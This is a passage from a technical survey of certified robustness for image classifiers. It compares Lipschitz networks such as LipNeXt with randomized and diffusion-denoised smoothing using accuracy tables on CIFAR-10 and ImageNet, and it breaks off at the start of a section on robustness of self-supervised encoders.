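AOL rescales the columns of θ, which needs no matrix inverse. If θ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the rows of θᵀθ sum to 2 and 3, so AOL divides the columns of θ by √2 and √3. The resulting matrix has norm 1 but shrinks some vectors to about 0.41 of their length. If the columns of θ are already orthogonal, the rescaled matrix preserves all lengths. SLL builds the activation into the layer. With a single neuron, θ = 1 and b = 0, it computes x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, whose slope is 1 for negative x and −1 for positive x.

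Convolutions are harder to handle because a small filter corresponds to a very large matrix. Cayley and BRO layers use the Fourier transform to split a convolution that wraps around the image's edges into one small matrix per frequency. They then apply their formula to each matrix. SOC adds up the first terms of the exponential series for every input. These steps need extra computation even after training.

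### Making the margins large

A small Lipschitz constant L does not help if the margins are also small, and ordinary cross-entropy focuses training on the wrong images. At L = 1 and radius 36/255, a margin of √2 · 36/255, about 0.2, is enough for a certificate. With two classes, the loss at that margin is still 0.60, so training continues to push for larger margins on images that already have enough. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.05 before computing the loss reduces the loss to 0.02, and training can concentrate on other images. Chiron and colleagues point out that dividing the scores by a temperature is equivalent to changing L. The temperature sets the balance between robustness and clean accuracy, with higher values favouring robustness.

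GloRo's loss has a different weakness, because its artificial class depends on only one competing class at a time. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, found that during the first 100 epochs on Tiny ImageNet, the strongest competitor changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of the images. On CIFAR-10, with ten classes instead of 200, the share was about 10%. Their EMMA loss raises the scores of all wrong classes together:

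L_EMMA = −log( e^(z_y) / sum over i of e^(z_i + ε_i · K_yi) ).

ε_i is the radius the network currently certifies against class i, limited to the range from 0 to ε, and is 0 for the correct class. If class i outscores the correct class, ε_i is 0 and training only pushes for a correct classification. If the certified radius is between 0 and ε, the raised score equals z_y, so the two classes are tied in the loss. Gradient computations hold ε_i constant because z_i would otherwise cancel out. Compared with an earlier GloRo loss, EMMA raised certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 28.8% to 30.3%, but on CIFAR-10 only from 66.2% to 66.3%.

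The same paper introduced LiResNet, which made deeper networks practical. An ordinary residual block computes x + g(x), where g contains several layers, and its Lipschitz bound is 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of g. That bound is exact only if x and g(x) can point in the same direction where g stretches most. LiResNet makes g a single convolution and places activations between blocks, so each block is linear and power iteration can estimate its norm directly. With 18 blocks on CIFAR-10, LiResNet certified 66.6% of the test images, an ordinary residual network certified 60.1%, and a plain convolutional network failed to train.

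LiResNet also gave the first deterministic certificates on ImageNet, with 45.6% clean accuracy and 35.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. It certified all 50,000 validation images in less than a minute, but randomized smoothing had higher certified accuracy at the same radius.

### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, ICLR 2026) scaled the approach to two billion parameters. It changes the update rule to keep the weight matrices orthogonal, instead of computing them from free parameters.

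1. Compute the gradient and remove the part that would lead away from the orthogonal matrices. With the learning rate, this gives a small matrix Δ whose transpose is −Δ.
2. Replace W with W·exp(Δ). Both factors are orthogonal, so the product is too.
3. At regular intervals, return to an earlier W and apply half of the updates made since then, which steadies training.
4. Once per epoch, replace W with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

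Computing a full matrix exponential at every step would be slow, so LipNeXt approximates it with I + Δ + Δ²/2 when the Frobenius norm of Δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05. The first omitted term then has a norm of at most about 0.00002. LipNeXt uses more terms for larger updates. Step 4 removes the accumulated errors, and omitting it lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 72.3%.

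These updates work for square matrices but not for convolution filters, so LipNeXt needs another way to combine information from different positions. Hu and colleagues proved that a filter acting on one channel, with wrapped edges, preserves length only if it has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter just shifts the channel and may reverse its sign. A filter that averages neighbouring pixels doesn't preserve length because it erases a checkerboard pattern.

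1. Add a learned value for each position, so that the network can tell positions apart.
2. Mix the channels with an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift a sixteenth of the channels by one position in each of the four directions and leave the rest in place.
4. Undo the mixing with the transpose of R, then apply a second orthogonal matrix and add a bias.
5. Apply β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of a share β of the channels, by default three quarters, and leaves the others unchanged.

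After the last block, ℓ2 pooling reduces each channel to the square root of the sum of its squared values over all positions. This step also cannot increase the ℓ2 norm of a change in its input. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 53.6% without the shifts and to 67.4% when every channel was shifted.

### Results and overfitting

Hu and colleagues compare the methods on CIFAR-10 at three ℓ2 radii. Accuracies are percentages. The last three rows give results for training sets that also include images from a generative model.

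| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21M | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC | 27M | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| AOL | 136M | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL | 236M | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | 83M | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68M | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
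| BRO layers, generated images | 68M | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, generated images | 256M | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt, generated images | 512M | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

LipNeXt overfits when trained without generated images. Increasing its size from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 2.6 points. In even larger networks, clean accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy fell.

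Extra data helped more than the choice of architecture. It raised the 256M LipNeXt's certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by six points, while LipNeXt led a BRO network a quarter of its size by only 0.9 points when both were trained on the same data. But the supply of useful data may become a limit. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size requires doubling the set again.

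On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius. The table shows clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86M | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet, generated images | 86M | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

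At radius 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is eight percentage points higher than LiResNet's, but LipNeXt still misclassifies 59% of the unperturbed images. At radius 36/255, it leads BRONet trained with generated images by half a point and has 23 times as many parameters.

The 2B LipNeXt network takes 17.8 minutes per epoch on eight graphics processors, compared with 10.5 for BRONet. The increase is smaller than the number of extra parameters suggests, partly because LipNeXt can train with 16-bit numbers. Brau and colleagues caution that the validity of the Lipschitz constant then depends on the precision of the whole training process.

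To study scaling, Hu and colleagues used 400 ImageNet classes and a perturbation radius of 1. Each result is again clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

| Width, 32 blocks | Result | Blocks, width 2,048 | Result | Blocks and width, 1B parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5 / 22.9 | 8 | 30.7 / 22.4 | 8, 8,192 | 49.5 / 28.6 |
| 1,456 | 43.5 / 24.5 | 16 | 43.5 / 24.7 | 16, 5,792 | 50.4 / 29.2 |
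| 2,048 | 45.8 / 26.2 | 32 | 45.8 / 26.2 | 32, 4,096 | 51.7 / 30.0 |
| 2,896 | 48.5 / 28.2 | 64 | 47.0 / 26.9 | 64, 2,896 | 51.2 / 29.6 |
| 4,096 | 51.7 / 30.0 | 128 | 47.5 / 26.8 | 128, 2,048 | 50.1 / 28.9 |

Each step in width doubles the number of parameters and adds 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. Depth stops helping after about 64 blocks. The paper concludes that 32 blocks are best for a fixed number of parameters, but the evidence is weak. The paper reports certified accuracies of both 26.8% and 28.9% for 128 blocks of width 2,048, and doesn't explain the difference, which is larger than the whole spread in the last column.

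### Attention

LipNeXt uses ideas from transformers but leaves out attention, their central operation. An attention layer replaces each image patch's vector with a weighted average over all patches, and the weights depend on products between the patches' vectors. Because the inputs multiply one another, the effect of a small change grows with the size of the inputs, so no single constant bounds the layer's sensitivity for all inputs.

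Replacing the dot products in self-attention with squared distances gives a finite Lipschitz constant, but the known bound worsens as the number of patches grows. Hu and colleagues tried Lipschitz versions of attention in 2023 and found none that could compete with LiResNet. They suspect loose bounds are the main reason. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

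Exact bounds are hard to compute even for a tiny attention layer. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) proves that certifying a single attention head is NP-hard with only two input vectors, if each can vary within a box and the query (the vector that determines the weights) can also vary.

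## Certifying by a vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works even with attention and other layers whose sensitivity is hard to bound, because it uses only the network's answers. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the network label each copy, and returns the majority label. The network is called the base classifier, and the classifier defined by the vote is called the smoothed classifier. A large enough majority proves that no small perturbation of the image can change the smoothed classifier's answer.

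Lécuyer and colleagues were the first to derive certificates for ImageNet from such a vote, but their proof gave smaller radii than necessary. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the largest radius that the vote alone can justify.

### From a majority to a radius

The noise is Gaussian and independent for every pixel value, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that the base classifier answers "cat" on a noisy copy of the image x. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier answers "cat" at every ℓ2 distance from x below

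R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The theorem holds for any base classifier, regardless of its architecture or size.

The proof compares the noisy copies of x with those of a changed image x + δ, where δ has length r. Both sets of copies form the same bell-shaped cloud, but the second cloud is centred a distance r from the first. The worst base classifier is the one that outputs "cat" with probability p in the first cloud and as rarely as possible in the second. It outputs "cat" at the points where the ratio of the likelihood under the first cloud to that under the second is highest. This ratio depends only on a point's position along δ, so the worst base classifier outputs "cat" on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to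 δ and something else on the other.

For "cat" to have probability p around x, the boundary must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The centre of the second cloud is r closer to it, so "cat" has probability

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

there. This exceeds one half exactly when r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, at least 63% of the noisy copies still vote "cat" after a change of length 1. Since the network could have this flat boundary, no proof that uses only p can certify a larger radius.

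The certified radius is much smaller than the noise. At σ = 0.5, a noisy copy of an ImageNet image lies at an ℓ2 distance of about 0.5 × 388 = 194 from the original, while the radius is typically between 0 and 2. Almost all of that noise is perpendicular to any given perturbation δ. Only the component along δ matters for the certificate, and its standard deviation is 0.5.

Salman and colleagues proved the theorem differently in 2019, by showing that Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Smoothing therefore gives any network a known Lipschitz constant, and the radius is again a margin divided by that constant.

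The two-neuron network shows how tight the result can be. With σ = 0.5, it classifies about 99.4% of the noisy copies of (0, 0) correctly as the base classifier, which gives a certified ℓ2 radius of about 1.245. The exact radius of the unsmoothed network is 1.25. The two radii are close because the wrong region has a straight boundary near the image, and a straight boundary is the theorem's worst case.

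### The algorithm

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling.

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and pick the most frequent class.
2. Classify n fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p that is too high with probability at most α.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

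The second sample must be fresh because the winning class is often overrepresented in the first sample by chance, so reusing those copies would overestimate p.

The table gives the results for σ = 0.5, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001.

| Votes for the class | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.495 | abstains |
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.12 |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 1.14 |
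| 99,900 | 0.9987 | 1.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 1.9, because the classifier might label a few copies outside the sample differently. After n unanimous votes, the lower bound on the winning class's probability is α^(1/n), which approaches 1 slowly as n grows. Certifying a radius of 2 at this noise level would take about 218,000 unanimous votes, and a radius of 2.5 about 24 million. With 10,000 copies, a vote can certify a radius of at most about 3.2σ.

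The certificate applies to the ideal vote over all possible noise, which no system can compute. In practice, Cohen and colleagues take a vote over a limited number of noisy copies and abstain if the leading class is not clearly ahead, which keeps the probability of returning a different class from the ideal vote below α. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, this procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Within the certified radius, an attacker can still make the system abstain by finding a change that brings the vote close to a tie.

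Certification is slow because it needs so many noisy copies of each image. On one graphics processor, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image with a ResNet-50 base classifier. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take 64 days. Predicting a label without certifying it took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

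### Training on noise

A network trained only on clean images usually misclassifies noisy ones, and p is then too small for a useful certificate. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on images with Gaussian noise of the same σ. This gave a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 49% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.

Later methods train the base classifier more directly for the vote. SmoothAdv trains it on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier, and MACER maximises the certified radius itself, according to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025). Consistency training rewards answers that stay the same across noisy copies and are far from an even split between the classes. All of these methods need a specially trained base classifier, usually a separate one for each noise level.

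### Removing the noise before classifying

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of it. The theorem still applies, with the denoiser and classifier together as the base classifier. Many earlier defences also cleaned up the input, but they tried to remove the adversarial change, which is why attacks broke them. Here the denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the method adds, and the vote provides the guarantee.

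A denoiser D can learn to reproduce the clean image by minimising

L_MSE = average of ‖D(x + δ) − x‖²,

where δ is now the random noise. But small errors in pixels can matter a lot to the classifier. Salman and colleagues therefore also used a stability loss, the cross-entropy between the classifier's answer on the clean image and its probabilities on the denoised one. Computing the gradient of this loss requires access to the classifier's weights. For a classifier that they could only query, they trained the denoiser on substitute networks instead.

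The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy in per cent.

| Base classifier | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pretrained, no denoiser | 12 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| pretrained, denoiser trained on substitutes | 56 / 31 | 34 / 12 | 30 / 4 |
| pretrained, denoiser trained with its weights | 60 / 33 | 38 / 14 | 38 / 6 |
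| trained on noise | 70 / 52 | 62 / 39 | 50 / 29 |

Access to the weights made little difference on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 it raised certified accuracy from 20% to 41%. Salman and colleagues also applied the method to four commercial image-recognition services, including those of Google and Amazon, without access to their networks. A denoiser made it possible to certify existing classifiers, but the certificates were much weaker than those for a classifier trained on noise.

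### Diffusion models as denoisers

A better denoiser reversed that ranking. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) combined two published networks without training either. The denoiser was a 552-million-parameter diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise of every strength. The classifier was BEiT, a 305-million-parameter transformer that classifies 88.6% of clean ImageNet images correctly.

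The only adjustment needed is a change of scale. At timestep t, a diffusion model expects an image multiplied by √α_t plus noise of variance 1 − α_t, where α_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows. For smoothing noise of standard deviation σ, the right timestep satisfies

(1 − α_t)/α_t = σ².

The method multiplies the noisy image by √α_t, runs the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image, and passes the estimate to BEiT. These diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, so σ = 0.5 on the usual 0-to-1 scale corresponds to σ = 1 in the formula, which gives α_t = 0.5. Halving the certified radius converts it back to the usual scale.

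Diffusion models normally generate images in hundreds of small steps, but a single step worked better here. The standard process adds fresh noise at each step, and the model fills in details that may belong to another class. A single step gives a blurry image that usually still shows the right object. The added noise caused the problem, rather than the number of steps. With a sampler that adds no noise, 18 steps raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on denoised images at σ = 1 from 35.8% to 53.8%, but each image needed 35 runs of the diffusion model.

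Training the denoiser on many noise levels also improves results at each individual level. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly classified 60.1% of the denoised images when the denoiser had trained only on that level, and 72.3% when it had trained on the full range.

Carlini and colleagues compare their ImageNet results with earlier ones, using the best of three noise levels for each radius. The table again lists clean accuracy first. DRT is a method for training ensembles of networks.

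| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| noise training, Cohen and colleagues | 67 / 49 | 57 / 37 | 57 / 29 | 44 / 19 | 44 / 12 |
| Consistency | 55 / 50 | 55 / 44 | 55 / 34 | 41 / 24 | 41 / 17 |
| MACER | 68 / 57 | 64 / 43 | 64 / 31 | 48 / 25 | 48 / 14 |
| DRT | 52.2 / 46.8 | 55.2 / 44.4 | 49.8 / 39.8 | 49.8 / 30.4 | 49.8 / 23.4 |
| denoised smoothing, Salman and colleagues | 60 / 33 | 38 / 14 | 38 / 6 | – | – |
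| diffusion model and BEiT | 82.8 / 71.1 | 77.1 / 54.3 | 77.1 / 38.1 | 60.0 / 29.5 | 60.0 / 13.1 |

SmoothAdv had a certified accuracy of 56% at radius 0.5 and 20% at radius 3. The diffusion method leads by 14 points at radius 0.5 and by almost ten at radius 1. Carlini and colleagues claim an improvement up to radius 2, but in their own table DRT is one to two points ahead at 1.5 and 2, a difference that means little with 1,000 test images. At radius 3, DRT leads by ten points. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model adds content that was not in the original image when the noise is very strong.

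BEiT had also trained on data beyond ImageNet, which most of the other methods did not use. Carlini and colleagues tested the effect of extra data on CIFAR-10. At radius 0.5, a transformer pretrained on a larger dataset had a certified accuracy of 63.0%, compared with 55.7% for a network trained only on CIFAR-10. After both had trained further on denoised images, their accuracies were 65.5% and 63.8%. Most of the transformer's advantage therefore came from handling denoised images better, which the other network could largely learn to do through further training.

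The large networks make certification slower. For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. The 10,000 copies for one certificate would take about four hours if that is the time per copy, or about eight minutes if it is the time per batch. For CIFAR-10, they classified 825 copies per second, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes.

### Errors of the denoiser

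A denoised image differs from the original in a predictable way. Hedayatnia and colleagues write the output of the diffusion model as

x + σ · (ε − ε̂),

where ε is the noise actually added, divided by σ, and ε̂ is the model's estimate of it. Any error in the estimate remains in the image, multiplied by σ. The classifier therefore sees images unlike those it trained on, a mismatch known as covariate shift.

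Carlini and colleagues had found that training the classifier on randomly chosen denoised images reduces the problem. Hedayatnia and colleagues train on harder cases. They draw random noise and change it by one gradient step to raise the classifier's loss after denoising. The certificate remains valid because only the base classifier's weights change. On ImageNet at radius 1, certified accuracy was 54% without further training, 59% after training on random noise and 64% after training on the harder noise. At radius 3, the figures were 13%, 22% and 29%.

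The ImageNet test used only 100 images, so the increase from 59% to 64% is a difference of five images. The 95% confidence interval for the 64% figure runs from about 54% to 73%. The evidence from CIFAR-10 is somewhat better. On 500 images, the method raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 42.8% to 46.6%. However, a denoiser does not always help. On MNIST at radius 0.5, Consistency training certified 98.0% of the images without one, while the new method certified 94.6%.

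Another approach lets the denoiser look at the image several times. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, start from pure noise and run the diffusion model for 20 steps. In the early steps, they move the model's current estimate some way towards the real image. Each of these steps passes on information about the image through Gaussian noise, and the proof has to limit the total. Differential privacy, a theory of how much a random output can reveal about its input, supplies the rule. Several looks through noise of standard deviations σ₁, σ₂ and so on count as one look through noise σ, where

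1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …

Two noisy observations of the image at σ = 0.71, for example, use the same budget as one at σ = 0.5. Once the budget is used up, the process continues without observing the image again. The radius formula stays the same.

The gains so far are small and limited to strong noise. Shpilevskiy and colleagues tested 250 ImageNet images and report only the certified accuracy at radius 0, the share of images that the vote classified correctly without abstaining. At σ = 1, Carlini and colleagues' method scored higher, 62.0% against 60.4%. At σ = 1.5, guidance raised the figure from 38.4% to 46.8%, but DensePure, an older method that also denoises in several steps, reached 45.6% without guidance, which is three images fewer.

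### Why one noise level is not enough

The radius σΦ⁻¹(p) grows with σ only if p does not fall too much, and stronger noise hides more of the image. Weak noise keeps the radius small, because the sample size limits it to a fixed multiple of σ. Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet results show both effects.

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
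| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

With 10,000 copies, the certified radius is limited to 0.80, 1.60 and 3.20, and the zeros begin at those radii. A published curve that takes the best σ at each radius therefore combines results from three classifiers, but a user can deploy only one.

The best σ also differs from image to image, but choosing it separately for each image breaks the proof. Suppose an image gets a certificate of 0.7 at σ = 0.25. If an attacker changes the image slightly and the rule for choosing σ now picks σ = 1, a different vote decides the answer, and the certificate does not cover that vote.

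Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, solve this by certifying the choice of σ as well. They prove that the noise level may depend on the image as long as it is constant near that image. If the choice of σ is the same at every distance below R_σ, and the vote with that σ is certified up to R_c, the combined classifier gives the same answer at every distance below

min(R_σ, R_c).

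Within that distance, every changed image gets the same σ, so the ordinary theorem applies. Sun and colleagues also formalised their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

The method takes two votes. First, a small network labels noisy copies of the image to choose a noise level, such as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Then the classifier labels new copies, made at the winning noise level, to choose the object class. Each vote is allowed to fail with probability at most α/2, so the combined certificate fails with probability at most α. Halving α has very little effect on the radius. With 10,000 copies at σ = 0.5, the largest possible radius falls from 1.60 to 1.59.

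To train the network that picks σ, Sun and colleagues estimate each training image's certified radius at every noise level, using just 100 copies. The training target gives each level a weight proportional to e^radius. If the radii are 0, 1.6 and 0, the middle level gets 71% of the weight, because choosing either other level would lose the certificate. If they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, it gets only 36%.

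The next table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 copies per image. Multiscale is an earlier method that uses the largest noise level at which it can certify the image. Multiscale and the dual method both include further training of the denoiser or classifier, while the methods with a single σ do not.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
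| σ = 0.25 | 86.61 | 57.02 | 35.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.49 | 49.46 | 38.20 | 19.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| σ = 1 | 47.98 | 32.17 | 25.16 | 14.49 | 7.32 | 4.89 |
| Multiscale | 76.51 | 39.15 | 28.46 | 15.95 | 7.91 | 5.31 |
| dual smoothing | 70.53 | 45.27 | 34.15 | 17.84 | 8.83 | 6.65 |

The dual method has useful accuracy at every radius and beats Multiscale at all but radius 0. But a single σ of 0.5 does better at every radius in the table up to 1.25, even without further training. The results are similar on ImageNet, where the method chose between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.

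| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| σ = 1 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| dual smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Sun and colleagues report a 17.1% relative gain over Multiscale at radius 1, or seven percentage points. Compared with σ = 0.5, the dual method loses 4.4 points at radius 1 and gains 17 at radius 2, so it is worth using only if large radii matter as well as small ones. The extra vote increases computation time per CIFAR-10 image by about 60%, from 14.07 to 22.58 seconds.

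### Small changes to every pixel

Gaussian smoothing certifies ℓ2 balls, and an ℓ2 ball of radius R contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius only R/√d. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers every ℓ∞ change up to 2.3/255, so Carlini and colleagues' transformer, after further training, has a certified accuracy of at least 65.5% at ℓ∞ radius 2/255. The best certified training in the earlier tables reached 65.08%, with clean accuracy 12 points below the transformer's, but it used no additional data and its certificates are deterministic. At ℓ∞ radius 8/255, smoothing certifies far fewer images than certified training. Covering that radius takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and dual smoothing certifies 8.83% of the images at 1.75, while certified training certifies about 35% at ℓ∞ radius 8/255.

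On ImageNet, covering all ℓ∞ perturbations of size up to 8/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, certifying that radius would require noise with a standard deviation σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white.

Other types of noise have the same problem. Suppose the noise is independent for each pixel value, with standard deviation σ, and an attacker raises every value by ε. The average of the noise over d values has a standard deviation of only σ/√d. Once ε is several times larger than that, a base classifier that uses average brightness can almost always distinguish noisy copies of the changed image from noisy copies of the original. It could therefore vote almost unanimously for one class before the change and for another after it. A certificate based only on the votes must hold even for such a classifier, so its ℓ∞ radius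 cannot be much larger than σ/√d. In 2020, Blum and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues each proved limits of this kind in more general settings.

Cohen and colleagues point out that higher resolution partly compensates, because larger images stay recognisable under stronger noise. Averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels turns a 224 × 224 image into a 56 × 56 one and divides the standard deviation of the noise, σ, by four. If the object is still recognisable at the smaller size, the larger image can tolerate four times the σ, and its certified ℓ2 radius can be four times as large. Since √d is also four times as large, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

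### Votes and Lipschitz networks on ImageNet

Randomized smoothing and the Lipschitz networks of the previous section both certify ℓ2 balls on ImageNet, so their results at radius 1 are comparable.

| Method | Guarantee | Data beyond ImageNet | Network runs per certificate | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 2B, Hu and colleagues | deterministic | no | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| noise training, Cohen and colleagues | fails with probability up to 0.001 | no | 100,100 | 57 | 37 |
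| diffusion model and BEiT, Carlini and colleagues | probabilistic | yes | about 10,000 | 77.1 | 54.3 |

The probabilistic methods certify far more images. Pretraining data explains only part of Carlini and colleagues' 32-point lead, since a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet alone already beats LipNeXt by almost 15 points with a small fraction of LipNeXt's parameters. Consistency training and DRT, which also use no extra data, reach about 44%. Sampling error in the test images is also unlikely to explain the lead. Cohen and colleagues tested only 500 images and Carlini and colleagues 1,000, but the 95% margins are about four and three points.

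A more plausible reason is that Lipschitz networks must limit their sensitivity in every layer and for every possible input, which restricts what they can learn. Smoothing leaves the base classifier unrestricted but needs much more computation to certify each image. For one image, Carlini and colleagues run networks with a total of 857 million parameters about 10,000 times, whereas LipNeXt runs a network with two billion parameters once. Smoothing also needs more computation in ordinary use, because the smoothed classifier takes a vote for every answer.

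For most purposes, the small failure probability α matters less than the amount of computation. Lowering α from 0.001 to 0.000001 reduces the largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies can certify at σ = 0.5 only from 1.91 to about 1.82.

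## Self-supervised encoders and votes over augmented views

Many image classifiers combine a large encoder, which turns an image into a feature vector, with a small classifier, which turns the vector into a label. A self-supervised encoder learns from unlabeled images, so one encoder can serve many tasks. If small changes to an image can change its feature vector a lot, every classifier built on the encoder inherits that weakness.

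### Learning from pairs of views

Contrastive learning trains an encoder on augmented views, which are randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of an image. The encoder should give two views of the same image similar feature vectors, and views of different images dissimilar ones. Qu, Jia and Gong (2023), in *REaaS*, use the loss of MoCo, a widely used method of this kind:

ℓ = −log( e^(s(a, b)/τ) / sum over z of e^(s(a, z)/τ) ).

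Here a and b are the feature vectors of two views of one image, and z runs over b and the stored vectors of other images. The similarity s is usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and the temperature τ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. Suppose τ is 0.2, the two views have similarity 0.9, and three other images each have similarity 0.1 to the first view. The loss is then 0.05, and it rises to 0.34 if the similarity of the two views falls to 0.5. SimCLR, another common method, works similarly but takes the other images from the current training batch.

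After this pretraining, a small labelled dataset is enough to train a classifier on the feature vectors, often just a single linear layer.

### Average agreement and the worst view

*RUSH* (Pang, Liu and Zhou, 2022) argues that contrastive learning makes an encoder naturally robust. The loss pulls the vectors of similar inputs together, which resembles lowering the encoder's Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant must hold for every pair of inputs, and the loss only averages over the pairs drawn in training. Suppose feature vectors have length 1, and one view in a million sends the vector to the opposite side of the sphere, a distance of 2. That view adds only 0.000002 to the average distance, and a test on 1,000 random views has a 0.1% chance of finding it, whereas an attack searches for such views deliberately.

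In their experiments, a classifier built on a plain SimCLR encoder got 92.6% of clean CIFAR-10 test images right, but 0.0% under a PGD attack at ℓ∞ radius 8/255.

Detecting this weakness does not require labels. In *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022) modified PGD to push an image's feature vector as far as possible from its starting point. For six self-supervised encoders, at most 0.1% of the attacked images were still closer to their own original than to any other image in the collection.

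A second measure, the breakaway risk, is the chance that an attacked image ends up closer to one randomly chosen image than to its original. For MoCo v2 this risk was 0.254%, so in a collection of 10,000 images, an average of about 25 other images are closer to the attacked image than its original is. A third measure, the overlap risk, is the chance that the feature vectors of two images cross over when the images are attacked towards each other. AMDIM had the lowest overlap risk of the six encoders, 34.3%, but also the highest breakaway risk, so the ranking of encoders depends on the measure.

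Such weaknesses matter even if the classifier is secret. Petrov and Kwiatkowska altered pictures of cats until a public encoder gave them feature vectors close to those of dogs, and vice versa. After 50 attack steps on MoCo v2, 76.4% of the altered pictures fooled a classifier that the attack had never used.

### Training on adversarial views

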